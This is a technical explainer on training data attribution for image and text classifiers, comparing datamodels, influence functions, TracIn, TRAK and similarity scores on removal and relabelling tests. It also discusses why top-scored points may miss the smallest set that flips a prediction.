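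Some of the 300 predictions may have needed no removal. Ilyas and colleagues describe sampling at random within each class and don't mention filtering for correct predictions. Since their networks get 7% of test images wrong, around 20 of the 300 probably had a negative or near-zero margin from the start. Later tests often avoid this problem. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, for example, uses only test examples that the original model classifies correctly.

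A confirmed estimate is an upper bound on the size of the data support, so better-chosen sets would make these predictions look more brittle. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the search with other ways of ranking training images, based on closeness in a network's internal features or on the gradients used in training. With the best of these, they needed to remove more than 600 images per target to flip 20% of the test images, compared with fewer than 40 for datamodels. Retraining also confirmed only 60% of the estimates from these other rankings. This comparison used 100 of the main experiment's 300 images and averaged 10 networks per removal instead of 20, but the fifteenfold gap is too large for these differences to explain.

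These 2022 results come from a small network that trains in under a minute, so we can't infer from them how many training examples a prediction by a large current model depends on. Researchers still use the test. *TRAK* ran the same search on CIFAR-10 with scores that take less compute and found similar brittleness, and *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) calls removal tests standard in attribution research. Its own tests still include ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, as well as a small network for pictures of clothing and BERT on a language task.

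### Mislabelling images instead of removing them

Flipping a prediction takes far fewer training images if they are relabelled instead of removed. For each of the same 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues found the wrong class with the highest average logit across about 10,000 networks trained on all the data. For a picture of a dog, this might be cat. They gave that label to the training images with the largest datamodel weights, using between 2 and 256 images, and trained 20 networks for each number. As before, they interpolated to find the number at which the average margin reached zero. For half of the test images, relabelling 35 training images was enough, about a seventh of the number needed with removal.

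Removing a similar dog from the training set weakens the support for a high dog logit on the target. Relabeling that dog as a cat does the same and also adds support for a high cat logit, so both logits in the margin move towards a mistake.

The removal and mislabelling counts therefore measure different things. If removing 35 images flips a prediction, the model needed at least some of them to get the answer right, because the rest of the training set was not enough. The rest might well have been enough if the prediction flips only when the 35 images are mislabelled, since the false labels could have outweighed it. A prediction can therefore have a large data support and still be easy to flip with false labels. The mislabelling count is a better guide to how vulnerable a prediction is to labelling errors or deliberate tampering.

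A datamodel can't predict the effect of false labels, because its only input is which images are present. This experiment therefore used the datamodel's weights only to choose the images, and measured the effect by retraining. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) instead extended the influence function to estimate how a predicted probability changes when a training label changes, and applied it to logistic regression on text and loan data. They too found that relabelling needs smaller sets than removal. They claim in the abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can always flip a prediction, but after retraining, their sets flipped between 39% and 87% of test predictions, depending on the dataset and features.

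### How accurate the predicted effects are

The guided search applies datamodels to training subsets unlike those they were fitted on. At α = 0.5, a random subset omits about 20 of any given 40 images and half of the remaining training set, whereas the search removes all 40 and keeps everything else. The chance that a random subset omits all 40 is about one in a trillion. For a given 20 images it is about one in a million, so probably none of the 300,000 training runs omitted all 20. The datamodel therefore has to extrapolate, and only retraining can show whether its prediction is accurate.

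The main evidence that the predicted effects of removing training points match the true effects comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who found a correlation between the two of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 (300 target images) and 0.90 on FMoW (100 target images). The rank correlations were slightly higher, at 0.98 and 0.94, and the agreement was closer still among removal sets chosen in the same way, such as by the most positive weights or by one of the rival scores. Averaging over 20 networks per removal instead of using one greatly reduced the scatter, so some of the apparent error with a single network was noise from the random seed.

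Part of the correlation is easy to achieve, because removing the top 1,280 images usually has a larger effect than removing the top ten, and any sensible score would predict this. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If a datamodel understated every effect by a fifth, the correlation would be the same, but the no-retraining shortcut would overestimate how many images must be removed. The guided search avoids this problem by measuring the margin directly, so it only needs the datamodel to rank the images well.

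Ilyas and colleagues then looked for removals that would make the predictions fail. They removed the top 2,560, 5,120 and 10,240 images, the largest set being about a fifth of the training data. The predictions became less precise as the sets grew, but the overall correlation stayed high. They also removed images that the rival scores rated as harmful to the correct answer. These removals changed the margin much less, and the correlation fell somewhat but remained high. The predictions also held up when they removed the chosen images and trained on a random half of the rest, which is closer to the conditions the datamodels were fitted to.

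They also removed between 20 and 2,560 randomly chosen images whose weight was exactly zero. This had a negligible effect on the margin, as the datamodels predicted. The result is reassuring about typical zero-weight images, but it is a weak test for groups of near-copies. The LASSO can set every weight in such a group to zero even when the prediction depends on the group as a whole, and a random draw from tens of thousands of zero-weight images would rarely include all ten copies of one picture.

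Finally, Ilyas and colleagues checked whether the predictions carry over to another network. They removed the same sets of images and trained the larger ResNet-18 with the same settings. The datamodels fitted to ResNet-9 still predicted the changes in margin, though less accurately. We would expect some carry-over, because image networks with different designs tend to make similar mistakes on the same data. But a set whose removal barely flips a prediction for ResNet-9 may not flip it for ResNet-18, which can start from a higher margin. The margin could then stay above zero even if the datamodel predicted the change accurately.

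## Cheaper scores and how they compare when points are removed

Most people who want to trace a prediction can train one network, or perhaps a hundred, but not 50,000. Methods that need less compute replace most of the retraining with calculus, using already trained networks to estimate how fast the output would change if a training image counted slightly less. Each method assumes something about how training responds to a small change in the data, and the accuracy of its scores depends on how well that assumption holds.

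### Influence functions

Training looks for parameters θ that make the total loss small. The total loss is the sum of the losses L(zᵢ; θ) of the training examples, and an example's loss is high when the network gives its correct label a low probability. For a target x with output f, an influence function combines three quantities:

1. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes as each parameter changes.
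2. The gradient ∇L(zᵢ) does the same for the loss of training example i.
3. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the total loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

If example i gets a little extra weight ε, the minimum of the total loss moves by about −ε × H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ). The resulting change in the output, per unit of weight, is the score:

score of i = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

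A positive score means including the example in training raises the output. Papers that use the target's loss as the output usually drop the minus sign, so a positive score still means the example is helpful.

The formula is easy to check on a model with one parameter. Suppose θ is the average of ten measurements, fitted by minimising the sum of (θ − y)²/2, and that the average is 5 and one measurement is 14. That measurement's gradient is 5 − 14 = −9 and the Hessian is 10, so its score is 0.9. Removing it lowers the average by 1.0, from 5 to 4, because the other nine add up to 36. The score is slightly low because the Hessian still includes the removed measurement. Dividing the score by 1 − 1/10 corrects for this and gives exactly 1.0.

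This calculation is much harder for deep networks. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so programs approximate the product H⁻¹∇L without storing H. *TRAK* tested Koh and Liang's version on CIFAR-10 using only the network's last layer, because with more layers the approximation diverged or the program ran out of memory. Scoring the whole test set would have taken an estimated 20,000 minutes on one A100 processor, eight times as long as training 5,000 networks for a datamodel.

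The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradients of the training examples cancel out. Training of deep networks often stops before that point, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that influence functions may then work poorly. Away from a minimum, the loss can curve downwards in some directions, and in those directions the inverse Hessian gives a shift with the wrong sign. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, but the scores then depend on the constant.

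Influence estimates can also change a lot with the network's architecture and regularisation. *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* (Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023) credits this finding to a 2021 paper by Basu, Pope and Feizi. *TRAK* cites the same paper and 2022 work by Bae and colleagues as evidence that influence functions can perform poorly outside simple models.

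### Following the training run

TracIn avoids the Hessian by looking at individual training steps. When a network takes a gradient step of size η on example i, the target's loss falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these falls over several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training:

score of i = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(x; θₜ) · ∇L(zᵢ; θₜ)

An example gets a positive score if learning from it also reduces the loss on the target. The sum includes the immediate effect of each step but not how later steps change that effect. If forty similar examples of dogs come later in training, they might have produced most of the same change without it.

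Unrolled differentiation does follow the later steps. Suppose each step uses a batch of B examples, and multiply the gradient of example i by 1 + ε wherever it appears. The original run has ε = 0, and setting ε = −1 removes the example. Let uₖ be the rate at which the parameters at step k change with ε. Differentiating the update rule gives

uₖ₊₁ = (I − ηₖHₖ) uₖ − (ηₖ/B) × δₖ ∇L(zᵢ; θₖ)

Here I is the identity matrix, Hₖ is the Hessian of the average loss on batch k, and δₖ counts how often example i appears in that batch. The first term carries earlier effects forward and shrinks them in directions where the loss curves upwards. The last term adds the example's direct effect at step k. After the final step, multiplying u by the gradient of the output gives the score.

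The recursion differs most from an influence function in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If an example contributes a constant gradient of 1 along a direction with curvature λ for T steps of size η, the influence function predicts a total shift of 1/λ, whereas the recursion gives (1 − (1 − ηλ)^T)/λ. With η = 0.1 and T = 1,000, both give 1 when λ = 1. When λ = 0.001, the influence function gives 1,000 but the recursion gives 95, because 1,000 steps are too few to reach the new minimum. An influence function can therefore give a high score to an image whose predicted effect would take far longer to appear than the training run lasted.

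*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) illustrates the same reduction along low-curvature directions. Unrolling also accounts for the learning-rate schedule and when in training an example appeared. But an exact calculation has to follow every training step, so the paper develops an approximation.

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC differentiates through one entire training run with a fixed seed. When they dropped a random 1% of the training examples and repeated the run, the losses MAGIC predicted were in almost the same order as the true losses and were close to them even in absolute terms. The other methods they tested often had rank correlations below 0.4.

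MAGIC's predictions got worse when 20% of the data was removed. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature, since a derivative describes only small changes to the training set. MAGIC adds up scores as the other methods do, yet its predictions were nearly perfect when 1% of the data was removed. This suggests that adding up scores is not the other methods' main weakness for small random removals. Part of MAGIC's advantage comes from using a fixed run, which removes the seed noise. Removing random examples is also a milder test than removing those chosen to have the largest effect on one target.

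### TRAK

TRAK replaces the network with a logistic regression, for which statisticians already have a good leave-one-out formula. Its output is not quite the margin that datamodels use. If p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, TRAK uses the log-odds,

f = log(p / (1 − p))

*TRAK* describes the calculation in five steps:

1. **Linearise the network.** Near the trained parameters θ*, approximate the output on any example z as f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*) · (θ − θ*). This is linear in θ, so the network behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels.
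2. **Shorten the gradients.** Multiply each one by the same random matrix, which reduces it from millions of numbers to a few thousand. Random projections approximately preserve the dot products between gradients, and the regression depends on those. Call the shortened gradient of training example i φᵢ and that of the target φ(x).
3. **Apply the leave-one-out formula.** The simplified version is: score of i = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ). Φ is the table of all the training examples' shortened gradients, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct label of example i.
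4. **Average over several networks.** Train each network on a different random subset of the data, average the two factors of the formula separately over the networks, and then multiply the averages.
5. **Remove small scores.** Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set to zero any that would cross it.

In step 3, the factor 1 − pᵢ gives a low score to a training image that the network already fits with near certainty, since such an image hardly affects the parameters. Unlike TracIn's plain dot product, the inverse matrix reduces the weight of gradient directions that many training examples share. The full formula has a denominator that corrects for the removed example, like the 1 − 1/10 in the measurement example. TRAK omits this denominator because it made little difference in practice.

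TRAK is closely related to the influence function. *TRAK* notes that step 3 also follows from the influence formula if we replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton approximation, whose curvature is never negative. TRAK's better results may come from this approximation, the use of all layers, or the averaging, so they don't show that the idea behind influence functions is wrong for deep networks.

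Averaging over five networks instead of one roughly doubled TRAK's accuracy on random subsets of a version of CIFAR-10 with only cats and dogs. Someone who can't train a hundred networks can save compute by using several checkpoints from each run. With 100 checkpoints in total, taking them from five runs scored 0.329 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. Stopping training early reduces accuracy more. With a smaller projection, networks trained for five passes over the data scored 0.204, compared with 0.308 for 25 passes.

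Effects on the training loss add up poorly, as do effects on the probability of a correct answer. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), where f is the log-odds, so a fall in f from 5 to 3 raises the loss by only 0.04, while a fall from 1 to −1 raises it by 1.0. *TRAK* therefore linearises the log-odds, and the logistic regression accounts for the curved relation between log-odds and loss.

### Random subsets and targeted removals

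The accuracy figures above are linear datamodeling scores (LDS), the usual check on random subsets. For a target x and m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of equal size,

LDS = rank correlation between (average output on x after training on Sⱼ) and (sum of the scores of the examples in Sⱼ), over j = 1, …, m

A value of 1 means that the summed scores put the subsets in exactly the right order. The LDS for a whole test set is the average over targets. *TRAK* used 100 subsets, each half the training set, trained five networks on each, and averaged the LDS over 2,000 targets:

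| Method | Networks for CIFAR-10 | GPU minutes | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, ImageNet | LDS, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 0.188 | 0.416 |
| Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 | 0.145 | 0.344 |
| TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.077 |
| Influence functions | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.114 |

QNLI is a language task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The datamodels used 30,000 networks on ImageNet and 20,000 on QNLI. The table compares the methods at a limited number of training runs, and datamodels can overtake TRAK with more. All the values are well below 1, partly because averaging five networks still leaves some noise from random seeds that no attribution method could predict.

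A removal test depends only on the highest-ranked training examples, whereas the LDS depends on all the scores, including the negative ones and the thousands of small ones that add up across a random subset.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 training images each add 0.05 to the margin on a target, so that removing all of them lowers it by 2. The other 49,960 images each add or subtract 0.002. A random half of the data usually contains about 20 of the 40, so the margin varies little between subsets because of them, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The other images together contribute a standard deviation of about 0.22. A method that scored the 40 images perfectly and gave everything else zero would have a correlation of about 0.58 with the true margins. A method that gave the 40 zero and scored the rest perfectly would reach about 0.82, but removing its top 40 images would lower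 the margin by only 0.08.

Singla and colleagues argue that targeted removal better measures how useful the scores are for debugging one prediction. But it takes more compute per target, because each target needs its own set of retrained networks, whereas the 500 networks used to compute an LDS can be reused for every test image. Removal tests therefore tend to cover 100 targets or fewer.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that the LDS also cannot evaluate scores for one specific trained network. Its reference values come from new networks trained on subsets, so scores that correctly explain an oddity of the original network could still get a low LDS.

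### Results when points are removed

*TRAK* repeated the guided search for support estimates on CIFAR-10 and found that scores from 100 networks worked about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000. At the speeds in the table, the 100 networks and their gradients take about 100 minutes, and the 50,000 networks take about 17 days. TRAK's scores agree only loosely with datamodel weights. Their rank correlation over the training images with non-zero weights was 0.26, compared with 0.00 for TracIn and 0.03 for influence functions. So two methods can evidently find similarly effective sets for removal without agreeing closely on how to rank the other images.

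TRAK also did well on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, *TRAK* removed the 400 highest-scored training pairs, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model ten times. The similarity between the target image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. On this scale, 1 is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of similarity across the dataset. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's own features lowered the similarity by 0.11, and removing TracIn's top 400 had no significant effect.

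Singla and colleagues got much better results from similarity on CIFAR-10, so that gap alone doesn't show that similarity is a poor substitute for attribution. They trained one network with MoCo, a self-supervised method that learns from images without labels. To rank the training images for a target, they fitted a linear classifier that separates the target's features from those of every training image in its class. The training images closest to the target's side ranked highest. This ranking puts more weight on whatever makes the target unusual within its class than plain distance does.

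They tested 100 CIFAR-10 images and removed up to 1,280 training images for each:

| Ranking | Targets flipped with fewer than 500 removals | Targets flipped with up to 1,280 removals |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised similarity, 1 network | 23% | 55% |
| Datamodels, 10,000 networks | 23% | 31% |
| TRAK, 20 networks | 16% | 28% |

With 100 targets, each percentage has a standard error of up to five points, so the first column shows little difference between the methods. The gap in the second column is too large to dismiss as sampling error. But datamodels fitted to the full 300,000 networks found smaller sets overall than similarity did. Compared with datamodels from 50,000 networks, similarity gave a smaller support estimate for 16% of the targets and the same estimate for 44%. Some of those ties may be images whose predictions neither method managed to flip.

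The details of the similarity measure made a large difference. Features from most self-supervised networks worked better than the features used in earlier comparisons, which came from a network trained on the labels. The linear classifier worked better than ordinary distance, and ranking only images of the target's class worked better than ranking all images. Singla and colleagues also tried the cosine similarity between training gradients, which needs only an ordinary network trained on the labels. It was weaker overall but found more of the targets that flip with fewer than 200 removals, so someone looking for very brittle predictions might prefer it.

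The ImageNet test used 30 images that the networks usually classified correctly. For 16 of these images, self-supervised similarity found a set of fewer than 130 training images whose removal flipped the prediction. For four of them, removing fewer than 16 training images was enough. TRAK found much larger sets, but it used only four networks because storing their gradients already took 160 gigabytes. The comparison therefore shows what each method can do with modest storage, and 30 images are too few to measure the gap precisely.

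They also used the scores to choose which training points to remove for MobileNetV2, another image network, although the TRAK and datamodel scores were calculated from ResNet-9. Similarity does not depend on the network under study, and it still worked well. It did better than TRAK with 100 networks and datamodels from 50,000 networks, both of which got much worse. Datamodels from 300,000 networks also got worse but still found smaller sets than similarity did.

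*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) starts from uncertainty about the target's output instead of a change in its loss. It treats the trained network as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance for each prediction as well as a value. The similarity between two examples is the dot product of their gradients. The score of a set R, called its information loss, is

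½ × log(variance on x without R / variance on x with all the data)

If removing R raises the variance from 0.02 to 0.08, the score is ½ × log 4, or about 0.69. The method builds the set one example at a time, so each new example's score depends on those already chosen. A faster variant, information gain, measures how much R would reduce the variance if it were the only training data. Preparing this variant takes about one extra pass over the training set.

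The removal test used 100 correctly classified targets from each of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 50 from RTE (judging whether one sentence implies another). On Fashion-MNIST, the information-based methods flipped clearly more predictions than any other method. They also flipped more on CIFAR-10, but TRAK's curve mostly overlapped with theirs. On RTE, an influence function using EK-FAC, a structured approximation of the Hessian, tended to flip the most predictions when few examples were removed. This result is better than older tests of influence functions would suggest, and it supports the view that the approximation matters at least as much as the basic formula.

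All the methods in this comparison were limited to the final trained network. This is a fair test for someone who has only one model, but it rules out averaging TRAK over several networks, which greatly improves its scores. The CIFAR-10 result therefore does not show that information loss beats TRAK with 100 networks.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated attribution scores from networks that had not been trained on the target dataset. They report that these scores remain informative across a range of tasks. This is plausible because even an untrained network's gradients depend on the input pictures, so similar pictures can have similar gradients. They also found that someone without access to the model they want to explain can get similar scores from a substitute network in the same architecture family, even if its size differs. A substitute from another family did not give similar scores,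 even after training to imitate the original model's outputs.

### Why results from different papers do not line up

**Candidate images.** *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* lets every method remove only training examples with the target's label, following Singla and colleagues' choice for their own similarity ranking. This prevents a method from gaining an advantage just by favouring the right class, but it also hides a weakness of information loss, which ignores labels. Information loss would give two identical dog pictures the same score even if one were labelled "cat", although removing the mislabelled one would probably help the model predict "dog". The same-label rule already excludes that picture when the target is a dog, and the paper acknowledges that the rule may inflate its methods' results.

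Removing many images from one class also changes the balance of the training set. Removing 1,280 dog images from CIFAR-10 eliminates about a quarter of the class and reduces its share of the data from 10% to 7.6%. That alone could make networks less likely to predict "dog", regardless of which dog images are removed. A fair baseline therefore removes random images from the same class rather than from the whole training set.

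**Number of retrainings.** The guided search averages the margins of 20 networks at each removal size. The protocol in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* retrains one network per target at each size and stops the search for a target once a network gets it wrong. Suppose the removals have no effect and networks get a target wrong in 10% of runs. If errors at different sizes are independent, the chance of at least one error over eight sizes is 57%, so this protocol would probably count the target as flipped. The average margin of 20 networks would almost certainly stay above zero. This noise affects all the methods in the same test, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the percentages.

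Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, separated disagreement caused by the choice of output from calculation error. They used logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, where the total loss has a single minimum and they could calculate the effects accurately. They changed only the output and compared the resulting rankings of training examples.

The loss and a smooth version of the margin gave identical rankings, because one always falls when the other rises. For the same reason, TRAK's log-odds give the same exact ranking of single examples as the loss, though sums over groups can differ. The correct class's logit and the hard margin, which uses only the strongest rival class, gave significantly different rankings from the loss. For example, if removing a picture lowers the dog and cat logits equally, the dog logit changes but the margin between them does not.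 Two methods that score different quantities can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

Li and colleagues also found that removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings, even with exact calculations. The effect of a single gradient step, which is close to what TracIn measures, was almost uncorrelated with the effect predicted by the inverse Hessian. They used a simple model with a single minimum, so the irregular loss of a deep network cannot explain this result. When they held the definition of influence fixed, the approximations became less accurate as the change to training grew. An influence function that works for removing one image may therefore rank images poorly when several hundred are removed.

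Researchers can test a gradient method by retraining without the chosen examples. A poor result may mean that the method calculated its intended quantity inaccurately, or that this quantity differs from the one retraining measures. For finding a brittle prediction, the reason matters less than whether the removal flips the prediction. It matters more for improving the method, because more compute can reduce calculation error but won't help if the score measures the wrong output.

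The table below gives the evidence for each method. The rows come from different tests, so their percentages and LDS values cannot be combined into a single ranking.

| Method | Trained networks | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | 50,000 to 300,000 | About 17 GPU-days of training for 50,000 on CIFAR-10 | With 300,000 networks, smallest removal sets overall in the CIFAR-10 test by Singla and colleagues |
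| TRAK | 100 for the strongest removal results | About 100 GPU-minutes on CIFAR-10, plus storage for gradients | Removal results similar to datamodels from 50,000 networks, in *TRAK* |
| TracIn | 1 to 20, with several checkpoints each | 60 GPU-minutes for 20 networks on CIFAR-10 | LDS of 0.056 on CIFAR-10, and no significant effect in the CLIP removal test, in *TRAK* |
| Influence function, last layer only | 1 | About 20,000 GPU-minutes for the CIFAR-10 test set | LDS of 0.037, in *TRAK* |
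| Influence function with EK-FAC | 1 | Approximating the Hessian | Tended to lead on RTE for small removals, in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* |
| MAGIC | 1 fixed run | Differentiating through the whole run | LDS near 1.0 after dropping a random 1% of the data, reported by Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Self-supervised similarity within the class | 1 | 800 passes over CIFAR-10 to train the feature network | 55% of targets flipped with up to 1,280 removals, reported by Singla and colleagues |
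| Information loss and gain | 1 | About one extra pass over the data for the fast variant | Ahead on Fashion-MNIST and close to single-network TRAK on CIFAR-10, in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* |

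## Why the top-scored points may not be the smallest set

Retraining can confirm that removing a particular set of 54 images flips the prediction on a picture of a dog, but not that every smaller set would fail to flip it. That would require ruling out all the smaller sets, and CIFAR-10 has about 10³³ possible sets of just eight training images.

A confirmed support estimate can therefore be far above the true size of the data support, but not below it. Finding one set that flips a prediction is enough to show that the prediction is brittle. Repeated failed searches don't show that it is robust, since a different set, even one of just two images, might still flip it.

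### A pair that leave-one-out scores miss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that networks have an average margin of 1 on a target. The training set contains two copies of one picture. Removing one copy does not change the margin, but removing both lowers it by 1.5. Ten other images each lower the margin by 0.12 when removed, their effects add up exactly, and no other image affects the margin.

| Images removed | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Average margin after retraining |
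|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both copies | 0 | −0.50 |
| Eight of the ten others | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Nine of the ten others | 1.08 | −0.08 |

A search that sorts by leave-one-out score starts with the ten images and stops after nine. Retraining without those nine confirms that the prediction flips, so nine is a valid upper bound on the data support. The actual data support is two, and neither of those two images is among the nine.

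Nothing in the search would reveal the mistake, since the scores exactly predicted the effect of removing the nine images. Checking the set for unnecessary images doesn't reveal it either, because putting any one of the nine back raises the margin to 0.04. None can be dropped, even though the set is more than four times the size of the smallest one.

Influence functions approximate the leave-one-out effect, so they have the same weakness. A datamodel fitted at α = 0.5 would find this pair but could still miss a cluster of ten copies.

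### When the sum is too large

Adding up scores can also overstate the effect of a group. Suppose images A and B help only in combination, so removing either one lowers the margin by 1.0 and then removing the other has no further effect. If the margin starts at 1.5, adding the two scores gives a predicted margin of −0.5 after both are removed, but the actual margin is 0.5.

Retraining exposes this error, because the prediction doesn't flip. The search can then continue down the list, but B stays in the set of removed images. If the ten images worth 0.12 each come next, the search removes seven images in total (A, B and five of the ten), when A and the five would have been enough. In this case, putting the images back one at a time and retraining would show that the set doesn't need both A and B.

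*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) names the two errors. In amplification, a group's effect is much larger than the sum of its members' effects, as with the two copies. In cancellation, removing an extra point undoes part of the effect of removing the others, a more extreme version of what happens with A and B.

They prove that both errors occur even in ordinary linear regression, which involves no random seeds. The size of the errors depends on leverage, a number h between 0 and 1 that measures how much the model's fitted value at a data point depends on that point's own label. If an influence function estimates the effect of removing a point as v, the true effect is v/(1 − h). In the earlier average of ten measurements, h was 1/10.

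For c identical copies, each with leverage h, Hu and colleagues derive

(effect of removing all c copies) / (effect of removing one) = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

With two copies of a training point, each with leverage h = 0.01, removing both changes the fit 2.02 times as much as removing one, so adding the two separate effects gives almost the right answer. The ratio rises to 6 at h = 0.4 and to 51 at h = 0.49, because when one high-leverage copy is removed, the other can keep the fitted line close to where it was.

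Hu and colleagues prove that even ranking points by the exact effect of removing each one can miss the most influential set. These individual effects are guaranteed to add up to the effect of removing the points together only when no point's label affects the fitted value at any other point, which is rare in real data.

For label flips in a linear regression, sorting the training examples by their individual effects on the prediction gives the smallest set exactly. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) write the prediction on a target as Σ zᵢyᵢ, where yᵢ is the label of training example i and zᵢ depends only on the inputs. Flipping one label therefore changes the prediction by the same amount whatever the other labels are. Removing an example changes the zᵢ of the others, so the combined effect of several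 removals is not the sum of their individual effects.

### How few observations overturn a study

Statisticians have studied the same problem for conclusions drawn from surveys and experiments. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) ask how few observations must be dropped to reverse a study's conclusion. They sort the influence-function scores and add them up until the predicted change would reverse the conclusion, for example by moving the estimate across zero. They then drop those observations and rerun the analysis. Yang, Jain and Wallace later sorted and added scores in the same way for text classifiers.

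One example from Broderick and colleagues is a microcredit trial in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect of access to credit on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. From one household's score, they predicted that dropping it would raise the estimate by 4.95, to 0.40. When they dropped the household and reran the regression, the estimate was 0.4.

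The original estimate was far from statistically significant, so that reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. But dropping 15 households, about 0.1% of the sample, produced an estimated gain of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which is statistically significant.

The summed scores were accurate in most of Broderick and colleagues' tests. For a study of the Oregon Medicaid lottery, they predicted 42 reversals across seven health outcomes, and repeating the analysis confirmed 40. Most required dropping less than 1% of the sample. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the method to gene activity and notes that the approximation works best for small subsets.

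A study can be fragile in this sense without outliers or a badly chosen model. If the scores follow a bell curve, dropping the most influential 1% of observations shifts the estimate by about 0.0266 × √N standard errors, where N is the number of observations. That is 2.7 standard errors for 10,000 observations and 27 for a million. The shift grows when measured this way because standard errors shrink as a random sample grows, while the effect of removing the most influential 1% does not.

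As with a removal test, a reversal after dropping 15 households proves only that 15 are enough. Broderick and colleagues were more optimistic about failed searches. They argued that if the approximation finds no small share of the data that would produce a change when dropped, then no such share exists, because the approximation would have found it.

### Small sets that the approximation missed

Later work by a group that includes Broderick gives reasons to doubt that argument. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,000 points along a line with a slope of −1 and added one point at x = y = 1,000,000. The fitted slope was nearly 1, and dropping the added point returned it to nearly −1. But the method of Broderick and colleagues selected a different point to drop, and the slope stayed positive. The added point had pulled the line so close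 to itself that its residual, the gap between its value and the line, was almost zero. In linear regression, a point's influence score is proportional to its residual, so the added point's score was also close to zero.

Calculating the exact effect of each single removal fixes this case, but not a case with several outliers. Huang and colleagues added ten distant points to 1,000 ordinary ones. The fitted slope was 0.52 with the ten and −0.99 without them. When they allowed ten removals, both ways of scoring picked a mixture of distant and ordinary points and failed to reverse the slope's sign. Statisticians call this masking, because the remaining outliers hide the effect of removing one. Huang and colleagues prove that as two points move far away together, the sum of their individual effects approaches zero even when their joint effect does not.

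The same failure occurred in real data. In a regression on 65,539 mouse cells, dropping 172 cells (0.26%) reversed the relation between the activity of two genes. Choosing cells by their summed scores did not reverse it, even when 1% of the cells were dropped. In a sample of 340 house sales, dropping three houses changed the sign of the apparent effect of pool area on price, and using summed scores did not find that set either.

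Huang and colleagues recommend running these checks and also making a scatter plot, where such points are easy to see. A deep network trained on 50,000 photographs has no equivalent plot, so masking is harder to notice there.

### Rescoring after each removal

A natural remedy is to remove only the top-scored point, refit the model, score the remaining points again, and repeat. Huang and colleagues found that this procedure passed all their tests, including the mouse cells and the houses, when each score was the exact effect of removing that point. Once one distant point is gone, the other distant points have more leverage, so their scores rise and the procedure picks them next.

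Rescoring also gives the right answer for images A and B. After the procedure removes A, the score of B falls to zero, so it moves on to the images that score 0.12. It removes six images in total instead of seven. Rescoring doesn't help with the two identical copies. Their scores start at zero and stay there as long as both copies are present, so the procedure still removes nine other images.

Hu and colleagues prove results that match these examples. When two points cancel, rescoring finds the most influential pair if that pair includes the most influential single point. When the best set is a cluster of copies and the most influential single point lies outside it, rescoring makes a mistake at the first step and can't correct it later.

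This is consistent with Huang and colleagues reporting no failures, because they count a failure only when a set smaller than 1% of the data would reverse the prediction and the method finds no such set. They think learning that three points in 10,000 are enough would worry a researcher about as much as learning that two are. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether a prediction is brittle, but too lenient for identifying the images the prediction depends on, since the search may return nine images and leave out both of the copies.

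Rescoring also improved results beyond linear regression. Hu and colleagues compared it with a single sorted list on a regression predicting concrete strength, a logistic regression, and a small neural network for handwritten digits. At every set size, removing the points that rescoring chose had a larger average effect, and rescoring did better on more of the targets. These tests measured the effect of a fixed number of removals, so they don't show how much closer rescoring gets to the smallest set that flips a prediction.

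The drawback is that refitting takes longer. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 inputs, Huang and colleagues needed 0.05 seconds to score each point once and 76 seconds to rescore after each removal. That is still fast, because linear regression has a formula for updating the solution.

A deep network has to be retrained before the remaining images can be rescored. Removing 250 images one at a time, with 20 networks at each step, would require training 5,000 networks for a single target. With ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, that would take about 47 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.7 hours for the guided search. Removing images in batches between rescorings would take less time, but a batch could again contain both A and B.

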